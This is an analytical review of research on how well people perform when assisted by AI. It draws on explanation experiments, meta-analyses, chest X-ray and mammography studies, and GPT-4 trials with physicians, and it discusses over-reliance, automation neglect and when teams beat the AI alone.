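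Some participants did work this way. Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written descriptions of how people had used the AI. In 90 of them, people mentioned the AI's confidence, and in 24 of those they described a cut-off above which they were more likely to accept its advice. The average cut-off for beer reviews was 83%. Most people described a looser approach, such as reading the recommendation before the review, or deciding first and then checking the AI's answer.

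People gained least on book reviews, even though the AI was as accurate there as on beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues found few book reviews that the AI got right and people found hard, so its advice could add little. Participants seem to have noticed this. In the descriptions, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT questions. One participant reported no longer taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers.

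Bansal's group also say that the AI's mistakes overlapped more with people's mistakes on book reviews than on the other tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong. If so, people had AI mistakes to catch, and the gain was small mainly because the AI failed to correct people's mistakes.

### What explanations added

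Explanations did not measurably change the team's overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's confidence and highlighted evidence for its answer scored 88%, compared with 89% for those who saw only its confidence. The differences on the other two tasks were also too small to distinguish from chance.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People became more likely to accept the advice in both cases. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less.

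This kind of harm can easily go unnoticed in an overall score. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in the team's accuracy on the cases the AI gets right cancels a loss of more than five points on the cases it gets wrong. If the AI's mistakes were concentrated in one group of patients, explanations could make care worse for that group while overall accuracy stayed the same.

The software's explanations might have failed because they were poor, so Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations written or selected by a person. For the LSAT, they adapted a preparation book's reasoning for the correct answers and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase for each side. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either. Better-written explanations need not produce better decisions, because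 a convincing argument for a wrong answer is still misleading.

Participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-selected explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was similar on the other tasks. A hospital that judged such a feature by asking its doctors whether it helped could therefore misjudge its effect on their decisions. The feature may still have other benefits, since the experiment measured only accuracy. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster.

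#### Explanations that change with the AI's confidence

Bansal and colleagues designed another method, adaptive explanations, to reduce over-reliance. In a pilot study, people who saw evidence for both possible answers were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than people who saw evidence only for its answer, but they also did less well when the AI was right. To combine the benefits of both displays, the adaptive method highlighted evidence only for the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was above a cut-off, and evidence for both answers when it was below.

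As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. However, their final accuracy did not improve significantly, for reasons that differ between the two halves of the task.

The AI made only one mistake in 25 on the reviews where it was confident. To catch it, a person had to notice a problem that neither the confidence score nor the explanation pointed to. On the reviews where the AI was unsure, it was still right on 18 of 25. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a recommendation meant giving the opposite one, and someone who rejected all 25 would have been right just seven times. Doubting the AI more often helps only if people can then work out the right answer, and the evidence for both sides may not have helped them do that.

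Every assisted group in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so we can't tell how much it contributed. They also saw the AI's answer before giving their own, which may have anchored their judgement. The participants were not experts, and Bansal and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical diagnosis. Above all, the researchers chose the reviews to make the AI and the people equally accurate. The experiment shows that people can achieve complementary performance in favourable conditions, but we need a wider sample of studies to find out how often they do.

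### The pooled record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. Many experiments tested several conditions or outcomes, which gave 370 comparisons.

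The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro's group converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Roughly,

*g* = (team's average score − average score of whatever it is compared with) / standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants' scores vary. The full formula also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In Bansal's beer-review task, for example, the team beat people working alone by seven percentage points, and the standard deviation was about seven points, so *g* was just under 1.

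On average, teams scored worse than their better member (*g* = −0.23) but better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64). If participants' scores had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, as they did for people judging beer reviews alone, a *g* of −0.23 would be a loss of about two points.

The average depends heavily on who was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues give these figures:

| Team compared with | All 370 comparisons | AI stronger (249) | Human stronger (121) |
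|---|---|---|---|
| Better member | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

When the AI was stronger, teams did much better than the human alone but much worse than the AI alone. When the human was stronger, teams did better than either alone. The figure of 0.30 comparing all teams with the AI alone is uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

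The positive result for stronger humans is a little less impressive than it looks, because augmentation and complementary performance are the same thing when the human is the better member. Any team that beats the human also beats the AI. The two figures in that column, 0.46 and 0.40, differ only because they come from different statistical models. When Vaccaro's group analysed these 121 comparisons separately, both came out at 0.39. AI advice therefore helped people in both columns, but it helped them enough to outperform the AI only where they were already better than it.

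The overall average also depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. The AI was stronger in about two thirds of the comparisons, and the average would have been higher if the experiments had included more tasks at which people were better. Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular tool.

The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than their better member on decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number (*g* = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not clearly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 comparisons came from these tasks. Most diagnosis is closer to the decision tasks, in which the person and the AI each produce a complete answer and the person chooses.

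#### Explanations and confidence in the pooled studies

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in team performance between studies that showed people the AI's explanations and studies that didn't, or between studies that showed the AI's confidence and studies that didn't. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to how people and AI divide the work.

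That may be too sweeping, because a feature can help in some conditions and harm in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback and tended to be associated with better results when they did. But feedback is not enough to make explanations helpful, since Bansal's participants received it after every answer and still gained nothing from explanations.

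In *AutoAnalysis*, their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but they did not report a similar link with complementary performance. This pattern would be expected if explanations mostly make people accept more advice. When the AI is more accurate, accepting more of its advice raises the team's score towards the AI's, even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. That would also explain why researchers found explanations so helpful in earlier studies, where the AI was much more accurate than the people. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than Bansal's experiment, which randomly assigned people to the different displays.

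The clinical evidence is similarly mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, researchers reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. But 22, including some of the same studies, showed that the format mattered, and that some kinds of explanation added to users' mental effort or led them to rely on the AI too much. Few of these general comparisons address the harder test of whether an explanation can help a doctor notice that an AI is biased against one kind of patient.

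### Why evenly matched partners gain more

A team does better than the AI alone when the person keeps a correct answer that the AI got wrong, and worse when the person keeps a wrong answer that the AI got right. How often each situation arises depends on how accurate the person and the AI are.

Compare the beer reviews with the fake hotel reviews in the table of earlier studies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to err on reviews that the person gets wrong, the figures are as follows:

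| | Beer reviews | Fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 87% |
| Person alone | 82% | 51% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13% of cases | 7% of cases |
| Person wrong, AI right | 15% of cases | 43% of cases |
| Team's actual accuracy | 89% | 75% |

Let *c* be the share of the AI's mistakes that the person corrects by sticking to a right answer, out of all those the person could correct. Let *d* be the share of the person's own mistakes that he or she sticks to when the AI is right. Then

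accuracy on beer reviews = 84% + 13*c* − 15*d* percentage points,

accuracy on hotel reviews = 87% + 7*c* − 43*d* percentage points.

On beer reviews, the team beats the AI if *d* is less than about 87% of *c*, so the person needs to be only slightly more likely to stick to a right answer than to a wrong one. On hotel reviews, *d* must be less than about 16% of *c*, so the person must be more than six times as likely to stick to a right answer.

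A person who can't tell who is right has equal values of *c* and *d*, like the clinician who overrides at random. If such a person kept their own answer in half of disagreements, they would score one point below the AI on beer reviews and 18 points below it on hotel reviews. The actual hotel-review teams scored about 12 points below the AI, as they would if people kept their own answer at random in about 35% of disagreements.

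Even perfect judgement would add only 7 points on hotel reviews, compared with 13 on beer reviews. A large gap in accuracy therefore reduces the possible gain and makes mistakes more harmful.

This arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks. Two of them gave very different results:

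| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the human's and the AI's mistakes were independent, always following whichever was right would have beaten the better member's score by about 15 points on the hotel reviews and about 14 on the birds. Despite this similar room for improvement, the team scored four points below its better member on the hotel reviews and nine points above on the birds.

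Vaccaro's group suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This seems plausible. A person who is right about hotel reviews 55% of the time barely beats chance, so they have little to go on when the AI disagrees. A person who can recognise most birds may see at once that a suggestion is absurd, or realise that a particular photograph is difficult and accept help. The comparison doesn't prove this, though, because the tasks differ in more than people's skill. People may also give their own opinion extra weight, which does less harm when that opinion is usually right.

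Shared errors, the cases that both members get wrong when working alone, limit a team even when its members are equally accurate. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which a clinician alone is wrong on about 9.5%, a language model (software that generates text) alone on about 7.5%, and both on about 1.5%. Someone who always knew which one to follow could reach 98.5% accuracy, six points better than the model. If the clinician were also wrong on every case the model got wrong, and their individual accuracies stayed the same, choosing between them could not improve on the model.

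In the example, shared errors are about twice as common as the 0.7% expected if the mistakes were independent. Amoei and colleagues argue that such overlap is likely in medicine because both the clinician and the model can get unusual or ambiguous cases wrong. They propose that before adopting a model, hospitals have it and clinicians diagnose the same cases separately, then count how often both are wrong. This takes many cases. If hospitals rejected the model unless the data clearly showed little overlap, then at the example's error rates, a clinician and model whose mistakes were independent would pass only 3% of the time in a study of 1,000 cases and 60% of the time in one of 20,000.

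### From older AI to language models

The 2024 pooled analysis stops at June 2023, so it covers few experiments with the language models that many doctors now use. The 2026 update covers only generative AI and uses almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons, teams did better than humans working alone, with an average *g* of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than their better member, with a *g* of −0.35. When experiments with extreme results were left out, the *g* was −0.20.

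The two analyses agree closely, considering how much AI changed between them. But they don't show that teams are getting worse, because the tasks and participants also changed. Both analyses found large differences between experiments, and the figure for generative AI comes from only 54 experiments that measured how the AI performed alone.

AI agents also did most of the work for the update, including finding the studies and extracting their results. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different developer checked another 30. This AI found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or numbers of participants, and it agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of those about which to include. The researchers describe their checks as small and say larger independent ones are needed.

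In the update, teams came closer to complementary performance, and outperformed humans alone by more, when the person and the AI did separate parts of a task instead of both attempting the whole task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer evidence is still only a correlation, since researchers may divide the work in tasks that are easy to divide.

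### What the clinical analyses add

Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast when they pooled 52 studies of teams in healthcare. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other. Strong and colleagues report that the effects in this analysis also varied with the clinicians' expertise.

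Strong and colleagues' own review found a much more favourable picture. Of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. But a positive result meant only that clinicians did better with AI than without it on whatever outcome the study had chosen. Of the 67 such studies of diagnosis, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself, so the other 31 cannot show whether the team was better than the AI.

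For language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found just ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that met their criteria, and could combine only two or three for any one outcome:

| Outcome | Studies | Clinicians with the model, compared with clinicians alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
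| Combined score for diagnosis and treatment decisions | 2 | 4.88 percentage points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 minutes shorter to 4.97 longer |

The accuracy estimate is almost uninformative because its interval runs from a near-total loss of accuracy to a thirtyfold increase. The average improvement in the combined score across the two studies is clearer. But Wang and colleagues calculated that a new study's result would probably fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better, so a hospital could not use this average to predict what would happen to its own doctors.

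Models also improved the quality of clinical documents, but with factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. A note can therefore score higher on how well it reads and still contain mistakes that matter to the patient. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

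## Radiologists reading X-rays and mammograms with AI

Pooled averages can't show why doctors with an accurate AI so often fail to match it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with a chest X-ray experiment. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford University's health system, with and without advice from an image-reading AI called CheXpert.

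### The chest X-ray experiment

CheXpert, an AI trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, uses only the image to give a probability for each of a list of findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, each radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities, some with the history, some with both and some with neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

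Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients once each. Another 33, who worked for a hospital group in Vietnam, read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the AI changes a radiologist's opinion of the same patient. Before starting, the radiologists learned how well CheXpert performed and saw 50 example X-rays with its output.

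Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital read every case, along with the patient's history, to provide the standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, who could be wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues focus on two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but they became no more accurate on average and took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked.

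A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's unassisted estimate reached an AUC of 0.88. A better method might reach a higher AUC, but this result suggests that even good teamwork would have improved only modestly on the AI alone.

The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. Extra information can't make someone less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been misusing the AI's predictions.

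### Two mistakes in combining opinions

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. The AI's output should multiply the radiologist's own odds by a factor that depends on how much more common that output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. The model of what radiologists actually do is

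log(reported odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight relative to their own. Agarwal's group call this automation neglect.

For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, and the AI gives a low probability that is nine times as common in patients without the finding as in patients with it. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should fall from 1 to 1/9, or a probability of 10%. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, the probability falls to 36%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which means recommending follow-up whenever the probability is above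 one third. This radiologist would therefore still recommend follow-up, although the 10% probability from correct use of the AI is well below that threshold.

But the radiologist would have recommended follow-up without the AI too, so the patient is no worse off. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight benefits less than they could, but never makes a worse decision than they would without the AI. Automation neglect therefore can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate.

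Their other mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both come largely from the same image. The invented figures below, for 1,000 patients, show how this can mislead:

| Patients | With the finding | Without it | Share with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| AI gives a probability of 25% | 20 | 60 | 25% |
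| Both of these | 16 | 40 | 29% |

A radiologist who sees a shadow should start at a 50% probability of the finding and lower it to 29% if the AI gives 25%. The AI's figure already takes the shadow into account, and it is usually higher than 25% when a patient with a shadow has the finding. A radiologist could mistake the 25% for further evidence of the finding because it is well above the 10% for patients in general. Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds for an average patient, but tripling the radiologist's odds would wrongly raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

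With the low weight that radiologists actually gave the AI, the estimate would rise to 57% instead of 75%, so automation neglect limits the damage in this case. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting the repeated readings according to what the AI's evidence should have meant to that radiologist. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the average was about 0.22:

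| What the AI's evidence should have meant, compared with how it looks on its own | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as strong | 25% | 0.095 lower |
| Same direction, but weaker | 52% | 0.032 higher |
| Opposite direction | 23% | 0.042 higher |

The gains in the top row almost exactly cancel the losses in the other two. If radiologists' only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, they would have improved in every row.

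The model describes what the radiologists did but not why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. A radiologist who wrongly believed that CheXpert picks up signs people can't see would treat its opinion as independent and make the same errors as one with a general habit of counting the same evidence twice. The remedy would differ, since a wrong belief about the software is probably easier to correct than that habit.

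### Which radiologists benefit

The average also hides differences between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of them improved with the AI. If hospitals could identify these radiologists in advance, they could give the AI only to them.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. They measured error as the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the probability a radiologist gave and the expert panel's average. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on error ranged from a decrease of 1.4 points to an increase of 1.3.

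Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, but the two groups improved by 0.07 and 0.09 points. A perfect prediction would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 points from one that got worse by 0.36.

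The radiologists' accuracy without AI did not reliably predict how much AI helped them either. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will probably do better on the next set, with or without help. If researchers use the unlucky run to measure both the radiologist's skill and the benefit of AI, weak radiologists will seem to gain a lot. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low accuracy without AI and benefit from it, but the link disappeared when they measured skill and benefit on separate patients.

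Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they judged their own accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is well calibrated by this measure. Average accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Accuracy was this high partly because many of the findings are rare and easy to rule out.

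Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were better calibrated than equally accurate peers, or less accurate than equally well-calibrated peers. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with a difference of 0.5 percentage points in the gain, and the same difference in accuracy with 0.7 points. These effects are large compared with the average gain but tiny compared with the variation between patients. Neither link was statistically clear when Martin used only 140 radiologists, chosen to approximate Yu's group, so Yu and colleagues may have had too few participants to detect them.

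Other studies do find that less experienced readers gain more. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, pooled 17 studies and found that AI helped junior clinicians detect an extra 21% of fractures, compared with 10% for senior ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu's result, because Zhang's junior clinicians had no specialist certification and at most five years of practice, while everyone in the chest X-ray experiment was already a working radiologist.

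#### When the AI is badly wrong

The size of the AI's own error predicted its effect much better than anything about the radiologist:

| Gap between the AI's probability and the panel's | Change in radiologists' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

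The AI's largest errors were rare, with only 371 readings in the bottom row compared with about 176,000 in the top one. Yu and colleagues warn that the AI's errors may be larger on difficult cases, which could affect how much the rows differ. But difficulty alone can't explain the losses, because radiologists read such cases more accurately without the AI.

The direction of the error also mattered. Radiologists did 2.9 points worse with the AI when its probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but 2.7 points better when it was too low by the same amount. An estimate that is too low can still help a radiologist whose own estimate is much too high. The pattern varied by condition, and for pneumonia and one related finding, radiologists gained more when the AI's errors were larger.

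These radiologists evidently could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, despite the 50 examples. The experiment can't show whether they would have learned with more practice, because Yu and colleagues could not separate changes over time from the random order of the conditions.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used records from daily practice to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

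This could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or merely that they had stopped questioning its results. To tell which, we would need to know whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Follow-up scans taken within 30 days provide some evidence for the cases where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot in the meantime.

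### What the Swedish screening trial shows

The best evidence on patients' outcomes comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, reports that in MASAI one radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9 and two read each one that scored 10.

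Earlier results showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%. The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these figures:

| | With AI | Without AI |
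|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on raw counts of 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The trial aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

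The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if interval cancers hadn't fallen. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, the trial's researchers report that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which women generally benefit from finding early.

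MASAI therefore shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, while doing far fewer readings. This is strong evidence of augmentation, from a real screening programme with two years of follow-up. The trial tested the risk scores, the marks on the images and the second reading of high-risk cases together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

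It also cannot show complementary performance, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. With the same number of false alarms, the AI alone might have found 350 cancers, which would mean the radiologists made the programme worse, or 300, which would mean they made it better. The published results fit both possibilities. Researchers could compare the AI's stored scores with later diagnoses, but if radiologists dismissed a mark the AI had flagged and the woman had no biopsy, nobody would know whether the AI was right unless a cancer appeared later.

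In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies that tested AI alone on screening mammograms. They estimated that AI found 73% of cancers and correctly cleared 92% of women without cancer. MASAI's radiologists with AI did better on both measures, but the pooled studies covered different women and software, so the comparison is only rough. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort mammograms, but not to replace the radiologist.

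The AI software is also changing. MASAI used version 1.7. In the Norwegian study, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost identical, at about 45%, so the upgrade may do little to help find the cancers that radiologists miss.

### Radiologists with AI against AI alone

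Reader studies, in which doctors interpret a fixed set of past images, can compare the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. Two reader studies published in 2025 did this, and in both the AI alone did better than the team on at least one important measure.

*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs Among Readers* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 people on 125 chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The participants ranged from radiographers (who take the images) with less than a year's experience to certified radiologists. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have a bowel obstruction caused by one part of the intestine sliding into another.

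| Task and measure | Alone | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, certified radiologists (AUC) | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Collapsed lung, junior radiographers (AUC) | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.965 |
| Bowel obstruction, sensitivity | 49.7% | 47.6% | 81.7% |
| Bowel obstruction, specificity | 77.1% | 93.0% | 81.7% |

Everyone in the collapsed-lung study improved with the AI, but every group still scored below it. The gap for the certified radiologists is small enough to be uncertain. Ho and colleagues had people rate each image on a five-point scale, while the AI used percentages, and a coarser scale tends to lower the AUC. Uncertainty and the coarser scale can't explain the radiographers' gap.

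With AI, the radiologists in the bowel study raised fewer false alarms but still missed about half of the sick children, most of whom the AI would have caught. They apparently accepted its advice when it found nothing and resisted it when it found something. Similarly, radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained most when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. In an emergency like the one in the bowel study, where a missed case can be fatal, most doctors would probably prefer the AI's balance of errors to the team's.

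Both studies were small, and Ho and colleagues deliberately included many difficult images. In the much larger chest X-ray experiment, when the AI, CheXpert, was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who saw its probabilities. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than it was, and they did best without seeing its probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend giving most cases either to the AI alone or to an unassisted radiologist. CheXpert dates from 2019, so a current system might be better alone on more of these cases.

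The results are more even for three-dimensional mammograms. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, pooled 13 studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for AI alone and 0.88 for radiologists alone. Seeing the AI's advice did not significantly improve radiologists' performance at any level of experience. When a study tested several AI systems, Lyu and colleagues used the best, which favors the AI, but they did the same for radiologists.

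Fractures are the clearest case in which radiologists may still improve on AI alone. In Zhang's analysis, clinicians with AI found 87% of fractures and correctly cleared 95% of patients without one. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) reports that AI alone found 82% to 92% of fractures but cleared only 69% to 89% of patients without one. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so they only suggest that clinicians with AI raise fewer false alarms than AI alone. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) concludes that AI alone does not consistently outperform experienced radiologists, particularly where the anatomy is complicated or the fracture is subtle.

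It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a radiologist with AI will do better than the AI alone, nor is it safe to assume the opposite. An AI's accuracy also varies from place to place. Ciurescu and colleagues calculated an average AUC of 0.89 for AI reading mammograms alone, but estimated that it could be between 0.73 and 0.96 in a new screening programme. Radiologists who override the AI would probably do more harm than good if its AUC were near 0.96, but patients would depend on them to catch its mistakes if it were near 0.73.

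## Physicians diagnosing with language models

A language model, unlike CheXpert, can read a whole written case, suggest several diagnoses and give reasons for them. Doctors can use it for almost any patient and can ask it to justify an answer they disagree with.

### Three trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues published an early randomised trial of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they gave 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, and the others had only those resources. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

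Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without it.

One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to write good instructions for the model. About a third had never used generative AI. But they may also have read good advice and rejected it, and the trial could not distinguish between these explanations.

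Goh and colleagues' next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), studied decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. For example, a two-centimetre lung nodule may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, but only for repeated scans if the patient has a short time to live. The researchers gave 92 physicians five cases and revealed the information in stages, as it would emerge in a hospital.

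This time GPT-4 helped physicians, who scored 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 seem to have done about as well as the model alone, but the model's score comes from only 25 answers, five for each case. The true difference could be anywhere from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points in the model's.

The scoring may also have overstated how much GPT-4 helped, because physicians gained points for good ideas and lost none for bad ones. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 points to 3.7. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. Graders found a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

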